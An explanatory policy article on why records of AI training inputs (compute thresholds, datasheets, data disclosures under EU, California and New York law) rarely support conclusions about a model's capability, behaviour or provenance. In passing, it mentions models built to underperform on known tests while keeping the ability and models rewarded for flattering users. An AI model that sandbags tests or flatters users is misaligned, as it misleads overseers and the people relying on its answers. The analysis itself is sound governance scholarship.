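# Why AI governance schemes that track training inputs have struggled to support conclusions about a model

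## What training-input tracking is and what it is asked to show

Training-input tracking means recording, reporting or publishing what a developer uses to make an AI model: computing power, training data and methods. Researchers proposed standard forms for such records in 2018, and since 2023 the United States, the European Union and several American states have made rules that depend on them. People use the records to try to learn what the finished model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its developer obtained the training material lawfully. The records have seldom settled these questions, and researchers disagree about why.

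### How developers make a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the developer gathers an enormous amount of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and a program compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text, but it does not yet reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

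Post-training covers the later stages, which shape the model's behaviour. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or another program scores them, and training makes the model give high-scoring kinds of answer more often.

Developers decide which websites to collect, how to filter for quality or offensive content, how often to repeat a good source, and in what order to train on the material. Later they write the instructions that graders follow and the rules that turn an answer into a reward. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) describes a data supply chain that runs from the people who write and upload material, to the aggregators who scrape or buy it, to the staff who clean it,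 and then to pretraining and fine-tuning. A developer who wants to describe its data therefore depends in part on what its suppliers knew and passed on.

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest input to record, since it comes down to one number. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation, such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers. For ordinary language models engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

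training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens thus takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under the 10²⁵ at which extra duties begin in the European Union. This count doesn't depend on what the training data contains. It would stay the same if a developer replaced every web page in the training set with the same number of tokens of computer code.

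Data is harder to track than compute. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that anyone can copy data for free, carry it on a hard drive or, increasingly, generate it with another model, whereas compute requires data centres and comes from a highly centralised supply chain. A record of data can also be almost anything from a full copy to a one-sentence description. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI*, a 2023 review from a company that hosts open models and datasets, describes this range. Google first released the script that built C4, its collection of web text, and left others to run it. The nonprofit EleutherAI offers a hosted dataset, the Pile. The LAION image collection consists of captions and web links, so users have to fetch the pictures themselves. Some developers add a search tool that lets outsiders look for a particular text.

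Filtering code, training schedules, grading instructions and reward rules also reflect a developer's choices of method. A developer could in principle keep all of these and hand them over, but recent laws and schemes mainly concern compute and data.

### Where the idea came from

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known proposal for a standard record of training data. Under it, the creators of a dataset answer a list of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which tasks it suits, how they distribute it and who will maintain it. The idea came from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The reasoning was that the characteristics of a dataset "will fundamentally influence a model's behavior".

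Gebru and colleagues wrote mainly for developers choosing a dataset. From the datasheet, a developer would learn which groups of people appear in the data and in what proportions, and could infer that a model trained on it might work badly for some of them. They had a recent example in three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, which were nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men but wrong for up to 33 per cent of darker-skinned women.

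Gebru and colleagues wrote that a datasheet was neither a tool for tracking provenance nor proof that a dataset contained what its creators claimed. The comparison with electronics also calls for caution, since a component may end up in a system whose behaviour has little to do with the component's own role. During trials, product teams at two large American technology companies tended to avoid the questions grouped under legal and ethical considerations, so Gebru and colleagues moved those questions into the other groups. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced questions that asked outright about compliance with factual ones, which left readers to work out from the answers whether the data was lawful.

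A second proposal from the same year, *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018), rests on a bolder inference, that a model trained on problematic or missing data will probably produce problematic outcomes. Holland and colleagues therefore argued that analysts should inspect the data before anyone builds the model, because a fault that surfaces after release is expensive and may already have hurt someone. In their survey of people who work with data, 74 per cent said their organisation had no explicit best practices for such an inspection. They modelled their label on food packaging and referred to a dataset's "ingredients". The prototype had seven parts, ranging from the file's name and licence to correlations with outside sources such as the census, and they tried it on Dollars for Docs, a dataset from the newsroom ProPublica.

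That prototype handled only tables with fewer than 10,000 rows. A reader can take in a table of that size from a page of charts and notice a strange column. The text used to train a modern language model has no columns and runs to trillions of tokens. Hugging Face welcomed datasheets for such collections but added that any single document is inherently limited as a description people can act on.

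Model cards, which appeared soon afterwards, focus on the trained model rather than its training inputs. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- to two-page document that states what a model is for and how it performed in tests, with the results broken down by age, sex, skin type and other relevant factors. The paper includes example cards for two systems, one that detects smiling faces and one that detects toxic comments. The template has a section on training data, but with the warning that it "May not be possible to provide in practice".

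Timnit Gebru co-wrote both the datasheet paper and the model-card paper, which describes model cards as a complement to datasheets. The people who began this work therefore probably did not expect a description of the data to replace tests on the model. Later writers on documentation have kept the distinction. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a standard form for reporting test results, notes that datasheets give no consolidated account of how a model performed or under what conditions.

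### How governments took it up

The voluntary forms spread for a while. By January 2020, Gebru and colleagues had reported pilots inside Microsoft, Google and IBM, and DeepMind later published datasheets with its language models Gopher and Chinchilla. Then the largest developers began to disclose less. Google had made the training data of its T5 models fully reproducible in 2019, but by 2023, according to Hugging Face, its announcement of the PaLM 2 model described the data in a single sentence.

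Governments' schemes differ because they began with two separate worries. Concern about privacy, copyright and discrimination led them to track data, while concern about models that might help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network led them to track compute, which they could count, and to test finished models. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports on training runs above a very high compute threshold. The EU AI Act followed in 2024 with rules on both compute and data. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and American activity moved to the states. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California had commissioned, called such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety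 and Education) on 27 March 2026. It shares some key definitions with California's SB 53, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

The main schemes compare as follows. The last entry, a bill of materials, is a parts list like the ones manufacturers keep for physical goods.

| Scheme and status | Input recorded | Who sees the record | Conclusion drawn from it |
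|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023; revoked January 2025) | Training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP | US Department of Commerce | The model may be capable enough to need government attention |
| EU AI Act, compute threshold (in force) | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | A legal presumption that the model poses systemic risk |
| EU AI Act, training-data summary (applies since August 2025) | Main types and sources of training content | The public | Provenance: what kinds of material the developer used, and from where |
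| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Training compute, measured against 10²⁶ operations | Chiefly the developer itself | Whether the developer owes the law's safety duties |
| California AB 2013 (applies since January 2026) | Description of the datasets behind a generative AI system | The public, on the developer's website | Provenance, including the presence of copyrighted or personal material |
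| New York RAISE Act (takes effect 1 January 2027) | Training compute, measured against 10²⁶ operations | Chiefly the developer itself | Whether the developer owes the law's safety duties |
| AI bills of materials (mostly voluntary) | Datasets, earlier models and software that went into a product | Customers, security staff and auditors | Provenance: whether a flawed or wrongly licensed part is inside |

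The California and New York statutes require reports, but mostly about things other than compute. In New York, a developer adds up the operations in the original training run and in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change it makes afterwards. The law covers the model once the total exceeds 10²⁶. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a guide for companies, suggests that the developer set out its computing assumptions in a memorandum of its own.

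Developers disclose different information outside the company. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, can register through a portal that the state opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires them to file a statement identifying the company and renew it every two years, and the supervising office may ask for further information on the form. The report that accompanies each new model gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

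Large developers also have to publish a safety framework. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, they define their own thresholds in it for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could lead to catastrophe. The compute count therefore determines which developers have to provide information, and they provide it in documents about risk and testing. California's rules work in much the same way. Similar rules take effect in Illinois at the start of 2027 and, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes, add independent audits of compliance.

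### Three kinds of conclusion

A reader may want to draw three different kinds of conclusion from a record of training inputs, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

Capability is what a model can do when someone uses it skilfully, such as finding an unknown flaw in a hospital's software and writing a working program to exploit it. If an unskilled user fails to get such a program from the model, that does not show the model lacks the capability. Training compute gives some indication of capability, because models trained with more of it have generally been able to do more. However, Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that extra computation and better tools at the time of use can now supply abilities that once required a larger training run.

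Behavioural tendency is what a model is inclined to do across situations, including ones nobody tested. Gebru and colleagues mention an early, simple case in which researchers took numerical representations of words that a program had learned from news articles and used them to complete the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to X". The completion was "homemaker", a stereotype that the system produced by default, without anyone steering it there. The source of that stereotype in the data is easy to guess, but the sources of a large model's behaviour often are not. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list attributing a model's behaviour to its data among the field's unsolved technical problems.

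Provenance concerns where the training material came from and whether the developer used a given item. For example, in December 2023 it emerged that LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, contained more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material. *AI Data Transparency* (Worth, Snaith and colleagues, 2024) traces the model's ability to generate such material to that training. The Stanford researchers who investigated also needed to know which other models had been trained on the dataset, but poor documentation made this hard to establish.

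A one-line entry naming the dataset would have been enough to answer that last question, but it would have left the other two kinds of conclusion open. Nobody can tell from a dataset's name whether a developer removed the illegal images before training, how readily the finished model produces similar ones, or what else it can draw. Even an accurate figure for training compute would not have helped the investigators.

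If two developers each use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model of the kind that worries the drafters of compute thresholds, officials have reason to look closely at both models. But they cannot tell from the compute figure whether either developer trained on pirated books, or whether only one of them rewarded its model for flattering the user.

Data records also have an indirect use that cuts across these divisions: they help a reader decide how far to trust a test score. Developers usually support claims about capability with scores on published tests. If the training data included the test questions, or close variants of them, the score overstates what the model can do. Hugging Face gives this as one reason why regulators need to know what a model was trained on. Used this way, the record supports a conclusion about capability only in combination with a test.

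Readers also differ in how detailed a record they need. A person who wants a company to delete information about her has to find her own entry among billions. A photographer who has opted out of data collection needs to know whether a developer honoured the request, which a list of the largest sources will rarely show. A bank considering a model for loan decisions may not need to know about any individual item, but it does need to know how the whole collection portrays different groups and what the developer did about it.

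### A disputed failure and four explanations

Some input-tracking schemes were never meant to support conclusions about a model, so saying that input tracking has failed already takes a side. Datasheets came with an explicit warning that they proved nothing about a dataset's contents. New York's law uses compute to decide which companies have duties, and a count used that way can't be faulted for not revealing how a model behaves. Ansari, summarizing recent writing on thresholds, finds growing agreement that they are useful for preliminary screening but insufficient on their own.

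Other schemes were meant to show more. Holland and colleagues expected readers to foresee a model's bad outcomes from flaws in its training data, the EU AI Act bases a presumption about risk directly on an amount of compute, and the training-data laws are meant to let outsiders learn what data a developer used. These schemes have fallen short of those aims, and there are four competing explanations for why.

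One explanation is that training-input records were only meant to select models for closer study, and any conclusion has to come from that study. Another is that current records contain too little detail, and are checked too rarely, to support many conclusions. Some researchers hold that even a complete and honest record would not be enough at present, because the science connecting training choices to later behaviour is missing. Others maintain that rules should be based on the finished model or the company that makes it, rather than on training inputs.

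## The view that compute thresholds only select models for closer study

Defenders of compute thresholds agree with their critics that nobody can determine a model's abilities from a FLOP count. They defend the count only as a way to pick, from a great many models, the few that deserve expensive testing. On this view, it is fair to judge a threshold by which models it selects and which it misses.

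### The case for a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest version of this defence. It considers a regulator who has to decide which models to worry about before knowing much about any of them. Capability tests would be more informative than a FLOP count, but nobody can run them before training has started, and thorough ones take a great deal of effort. A model may also have a dangerous ability that testers fail to find, and a developer can build a model that does badly on a known test but keeps the ability the test was meant to measure.

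Compute avoids most of these difficulties. Engineers can calculate the total from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from the chips used and how long they run. For example, one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Large runs cost millions of dollars, so developers plan them carefully and know the approximate total before training begins. A regulator can therefore ask for stronger security while the run is still under way. Heim and Koessler add that the company renting out the chips could confirm the total without seeing the developer's data or code, although how well such checks would work is a separate question.

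A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold also gets a weaker model, if the design and training method stay the same. Because training costs more as compute rises, a high threshold leaves small firms and universities alone. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, which they call optimistic, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, not counting staff and earlier experiments.

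Compute's correlation with capability is its most important property and the one critics dispute most. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of correlations from compute to risk. More compute goes with lower loss (loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text). Lower loss goes with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, because people can misuse the model for worse things and will rely on it more. All three correlations are loose. If each were 0.8 and nothing else linked compute to risk, compute and risk would correlate at only about 0.5.

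Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, so they would use it to trigger only duties that are light or that a regulator can later lift, such as notifying an authority, testing the model and guarding it against theft. Test results would decide whether heavier duties apply. Pistillo and colleagues reach a similar view on legal grounds in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, where they describe a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". They also suggest that courts might treat a very large training run as a sign that the developer should have foreseen harm. That goes beyond filtering, because the court would be drawing a conclusion from the amount of compute itself.

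Regulators in other fields already use crude first filters. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, but reaching that number does not mean a platform is harmful. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before studying the ecological risk in detail.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion article in Transformer, bases its argument mainly on cost. It appeared a month after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked whether rules should depend on a model's actual risks, regardless of the computing behind it. Without some threshold, according to the article, every new model would need tests for dangerous capabilities, and start-ups would suffer most from the expense. The number of users cannot replace compute at this stage, because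 nobody can count users until the model is released.

All of this concerns capability. Heim and Koessler write that copyright and privacy problems arise at any scale and should be covered by rules on all general-purpose models. They add that unfair treatment in hiring or education should be covered by rules on using models in those areas.

### The European presumption

The EU AI Act is the best test of whether a law can use compute only to select models for closer study, because a provider that crosses its threshold takes on substantial duties beyond paperwork. The European Commission's official online text of *Article 51* gives two ways for a general-purpose model to count as one "with systemic risk". One is to have high-impact capabilities, defined in the Act as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them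 if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The other is for the Commission to decide that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The rule of thumb for training compute shows on which side of the threshold a model falls:

- 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

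The smaller model stays below the threshold, but would cross it if the developer kept training it to about 24 trillion tokens. The larger model's training compute is almost four times the threshold. Its figures match those of Llama 3 405B, an openly released model from Meta. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that RTR, the Austrian regulator, estimates that model's training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

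The provider of the larger model must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

The provider can also contest the classification, as the Commission explains in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to a summary on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the provider has to show from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk. Under Article 52 of the Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, the Commission must reject arguments that the provider has not sufficiently substantiated, and the model then keeps its classification.

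Lawyers disagree about how much the compute count establishes. Heim and Koessler treat a model that crosses the threshold as one the law presumes to pose systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads the presumption more narrowly, as covering only high-impact capabilities, so the model must also pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it elsewhere. Under this reading, the provider of a very large but harmless model would find it easier to avoid the systemic-risk classification.

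The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the dataset, the kinds of input and output, and how many people and businesses use the model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a large model of biological sequences. ESM3 took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold, and the argument relies partly on its unusual kinds of input and output.

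The European rule largely has the structure its defenders ask for, since models above the threshold can be taken out of the systemic-risk category and models below it can be put in. But if a provider sends weak arguments for removing a model, or none, the model stays in the category because of its training compute alone. The provider's duties then include reducing risks as well as looking for them, whereas a pure filter would lead only to closer study. Heim and Koessler noticed this and hoped that the codes of practice under the Act would tie the heavier measures to test results.

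### A fixed threshold and improving methods

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations, through better designs, better training algorithms and more careful use of data. This is usually called algorithmic efficiency. As it improves, a fixed threshold corresponds to a higher level of capability each year, so a model as capable as one that once needed 10²⁵ FLOP will later fall below a threshold set at that level. How fast this happens depends on the yearly gain, as the following calculation for a three-year gap shows. The last column assumes that every chip runs at its rated speed, which real training runs do not achieve.

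| Assumed efficiency gain | Compute needed after three years | Time on 1,000 A100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ FLOP | About a year |
| 2.5-fold a year | 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP | About 23 days |
| 3-fold a year | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | About 14 days |
| 6-fold a year | 4.6 × 10²² FLOP | Less than 2 days |

The 2.5-fold rate comes from an estimate, cited by Pistillo and colleagues, that better algorithms contribute as much every nine months as a doubling of the compute budget. The 3-fold and 6-fold rates are assumptions that show what faster progress would mean. Heim and Koessler found only a few papers that measure efficiency gains, and the size of the gain depends on the metric, since a method may reduce loss a lot but help less on a practical task. The uncertainty also compounds, so after three years the 3-fold and 6-fold assumptions differ by a factor of eight. At the 6-fold rate, the compute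 needed to train the model has by then fallen below 10²³ FLOP, the level at which, according to Digital Magazin, the Commission begins to treat a model as general-purpose.

Whether any of this ruins the filter depends on what officials want to catch. If they fear a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as that ability takes less compute to produce, and it will then cover more and more small companies and university groups. Heim and Koessler regard the efficiency trend as an upper limit on how fast the threshold would need to fall, because society may learn to cope with a given ability and defenders may gain more from it than attackers do.

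If officials instead want to watch the most advanced models at any given time, the threshold should rise, because developers keep making their largest training runs larger. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), the largest model of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training compute at the frontier has grown about four- to fivefold a year. Three years of fourfold annual growth from there would bring the largest run to 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 320 times the European threshold.

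Heim and Koessler think the EU AI Act belongs in this second group, since it defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models without fixing a date. But many people who discuss the threshold have the first purpose in mind, so a figure of 10²⁵ can be too high for them and too low for the Act's own definition.

### Hooker's critique and the replies

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, which calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main evidence is the progress of small models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models, the best models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average score of about 39 per cent to about 77 per cent in roughly two years. She also found that a growing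 number of large models scored below the best small ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they look, because they concern only parameters, and compute also depends on the number of training tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, while one with 176 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²³. The smaller model used more compute, so ranking them by compute gives the correct order. This doesn't refute Hooker's broader claim, since she also cites many studies in which cleaner data and better training methods raised performance without more compute.

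Her objection to how the numbers were chosen is stronger. No government that adopted 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ had explained why it chose that figure and not one ten times larger or smaller. A threshold that is too low gives officials more reports about harmless models than they can handle, while one that is too high becomes what she calls decorative.

Hooker used biology as a test case. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The protein model xTrimoPGLM used about six times that amount, but Hooker saw no sign that it or its peers posed a decidedly different risk from earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological material just under half of the training data. Heim and Koessler offer little defense of thresholds in biology. They are unsure whether thresholds make sense there at all, because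 researchers have published little on how such models improve with scale and because data quality matters much more.

In another example, Hooker compares two models trained with equal compute, only one of which has had safety training. Both count the same toward the threshold. Someone who holds that thresholds only select models for closer study can accept this, because both models would go on to testing, and the tests should tell them apart. The example is a serious objection only if the compute count is meant to measure risk, which is how Hooker reads the laws. Heim and Koessler reply that her paper lacks nuance about what thresholds can do and misdescribes the rules that use them.

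Hooker also complained that no policy had explained how to count training compute. In a mixture-of-experts model, for instance, each piece of text passes through only some of the parameters, so a developer who left out the idle ones would report a lower total. The European Commission (2025) has since attached an annex on training compute to its guidelines, which answers part of the complaint, at least in Europe.

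She proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to the range of models released each year, combined with an index of several measures of risk. Heim and Koessler do not object to a moving threshold and discuss one themselves, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. They would keep the index for a later stage, because a first filter has to work before the model exists, and most of the information for an index becomes available only afterwards.

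### Why loss is easier to predict than ability

Both sides rely on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A common form is:

loss = E + A / Cᵅ

Here C is training compute, E is the loss that more compute cannot remove, and A and α are constants estimated from smaller runs. If α is 0.05, using ten times as much compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11 per cent. For a fixed method and suitable data, these curves have fit well over large ranges of compute.

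Predictions of what a model can do have been less successful. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) contrasts the well-established laws for loss with a much less conclusive literature on particular tasks, known as downstream tasks.

Part of the reason is that loss is an average over an enormous number of small predictions, so individual oddities cancel out, while a test score depends on a few specific comparisons. For example, a model might give the right option on a multiple-choice question a probability of 30 per cent and the most likely wrong one 28 per cent. After more training, it gives the right option 36 per cent and the wrong one 40 per cent. Its loss on the correct answer has fallen, but it now gets the question wrong.

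Tasks with many steps produce a different irregularity, in which a smooth improvement in accuracy per step looks like a sudden leap in the score. If a calculation takes twenty steps and the model gets each right 90 per cent of the time, it finishes correctly in about 12 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, it succeeds in about 82 per cent. Pistillo and colleagues describe such a case from the development of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP.

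Some researchers conclude that these leaps come from the choice of score, and that a finer measure would show gradual progress. Even if they are right, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters to a regulator, because a half-correct design for a weapon may be useless while a fully correct one may be catastrophic.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, collected existing data on attempts to predict the task performance of larger models from the pretraining loss of smaller ones. In 39 per cent of cases, the results closely followed a linear trend once researchers had transformed the scores to make one possible. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment's set-up could change the trend completely.

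That result weakens any claim that a particular danger begins at a particular FLOP figure. It does less to undermine the use of compute as a filter, because filtering requires only that performance generally improve as models grow, even if the trend is far from a straight line. But officials are left without a scientific reason for putting the threshold at 10²⁵ rather than somewhere else, as Hooker also argued.

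*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews work linking loss directly to capability, rather than through compute. Researchers found that loss closely matched capability even when they changed the model's size, its architecture and the way it splits text into tokens, provided that they kept the pretraining data the same. But regulators compare models from different companies, which use different data. Two models with the same compute, or even the same loss, may therefore differ in what they can do because of their data, which a FLOP count does not measure.

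### Compute that the count can miss

The defence was easier to make when nearly all the work of producing a capable model took place in one long pretraining run. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only that run's compute. In the data they had, fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and at most about 14 per cent, excluding a small robotics model. They also thought it impractical to recount whenever somebody adapted a model. A recital of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in the total.

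Even the broader count can miss much of the compute behind a model. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". Generating text takes roughly 2 operations per parameter per token, so a teacher with 405 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to write a trillion tokens. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on them adds roughly 5 × 10²² FLOP. The sum is less than a tenth of the European threshold, yet much of the student's ability comes from a teacher that took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The recital mentions generating the data but not training the teacher. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models among the ways a developer could obtain comparable capabilities and perhaps remain below the threshold altogether.

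Reinforcement learning creates a different problem. The model has to produce many attempts before training can reward the good ones, and the rule of thumb, which multiplies parameters by training tokens, omits the compute used to generate them. If developers move a large share of their computing from pretraining to this later stage, a count of pretraining alone becomes a poor guide to the finished model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates training compute, has concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute in total than the older GPT-4.5. This is a problem for ranking leading models by compute, but a threshold that both models exceed would still select both for closer study.

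A person can also use more compute to run the finished model, by letting it reason longer or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. The training total stays the same. Hooker cites an estimate, as do Heim and Koessler, that improvements made after pretraining can raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might then perform like one trained with between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵, a range that includes the European threshold. Ansari suggests a larger gap, in which a capability that needs 10²⁶ training FLOP when the model answers in one pass may need only 10²⁴ when it can sample and reason at length. He offers those numbers as a possibility, not as an experimental result.

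Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, thinks that inference compute threatens the whole approach. He also notes that returns from extra inference compute tend to level off, so a model of GPT-4's standard given 100,000 times its usual amount might be unable to use most of it. Overcoming this takes considerable research. Including inference compute in a threshold would also be awkward, since the total would vary with each customer and task, and the developer cannot know it when training ends.

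In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected such improvements to leave the order of models mostly intact. A technique that helps a small model usually helps a large one as much, and sometimes more, so they doubted that any technique would let a model skip several generations of scaling. As a precaution, they suggested a threshold about ten times lower than current techniques would justify. Their reply is reasonable for a regulator who wants to follow the leading models, but it doesn't help one who fears a fixed level of capability, because a small model can reach that level even while a larger one moves further ahead.

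Transformer's article proposes some fixes, such as counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or covering any model whose capabilities resemble those of models above the threshold. The article calls the second fix "a bit of a fudge". To apply it, an official would have to test a model before knowing whether it needed testing.

### The growing number of models above the threshold

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that a handful of models in the EU, or somewhat more, exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, and only one company had officially reported such a figure. By April 2025, Kumar and Manning cited Epoch AI's estimate that about 30 publicly available models worldwide had passed that threshold, two of which also exceeded 10²⁶. These are mostly outsiders' estimates. Digital Magazin notes that the companies behind closed models have not officially published exact training compute totals.

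Kumar and Manning then forecast how many models would exceed each compute threshold by the end of 2028. They projected that the world's total AI computing would grow at a median rate of about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that training released models would take 40 per cent of it in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent after that. Dividing this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023, they arrived at 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶.

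Not all of these would fall under European law. Some developers will never offer their models in the EU, and it is unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose models. But the forecast could also be too low, because it leaves out companies that modify someone else's model and may take on duties of their own, and its database omits many less prominent models.

The forecast is steadier for a threshold that follows the frontier. Kumar and Manning also counted the models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, and their median forecast stayed at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, which a testing body could plan for.

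The number of models above a threshold affects the legal presumption as well as the workload. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. This was plausible when only a few companies had trained models that large. With 165 models above the threshold, the presumption would be wrong for most of them. The threshold would still work as a filter, since the leading models would be above it, but exceeding it would no longer support the conclusion that a model is among the most advanced.

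Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without reopening the whole law. The article gives no formula or timetable. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The Commission was due to gain powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models that August. In late November 2026, its website still gave the threshold as 10²⁵, in a text consolidated as of 27 July, so a provider whose model has crossed the threshold but fallen well behind the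 leaders still has to make that case to the Commission.

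## The view that data disclosures are too thin and weakly enforced

Nobody can tell from a FLOP count what data a developer used to train a model. California and the European Union now require developers to describe their training data, but several of the largest companies have responded with a few vague paragraphs. Many researchers who favour disclosure argue that legislators required too little detail and gave nobody the means to check it, and that better rules would let outsiders draw conclusions they cannot draw now.

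*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this case by describing three gaps. The specification gap is between what a law aims to achieve and what it requires developers to disclose. The enforcement gap is between the legal duty to disclose and what is done to make developers fulfil it truthfully. The impact gap remains when a disclosure is detailed and accurate but nobody can use it to change how developers behave.

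### How much of the data a reader needs to see

Shen and colleagues, who all work at Stanford University, distinguish two levels of disclosure. At the first, a developer describes its data in documents, and at the second it gives outsiders some access to the data itself. Each level comes in several forms:

| Form of disclosure | What the developer provides | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
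| Dataset information | A description of the data's contents, size and processing | Does the data include any personal information? |
| Supply-chain information | A description of how the developer got the data, from whom and on what terms | Did the developer buy a licence? |
| Membership access | A yes or no for any item an outsider submits | Is my novel in the training data? |
| Subset access | Part of the data, such as a sample | What share of the text is in Portuguese? |
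| Full access | All the data behind one or more stages of training | Any question about the contents |

More access to training data does not always help with a given question. Suppose a developer releases a random sample of 10,000 documents from a training set of 10 billion. If 2 per cent of the sample is in Portuguese, the share in the whole set is almost certainly between about 1.6 and 2.4 per cent. But the chance that the sample includes one particular novel is one in a million. A search tool would find the novel at once but give a poor picture of the whole collection. Even a complete copy of the data would not show what the developer paid for it or whether the people in it consented.

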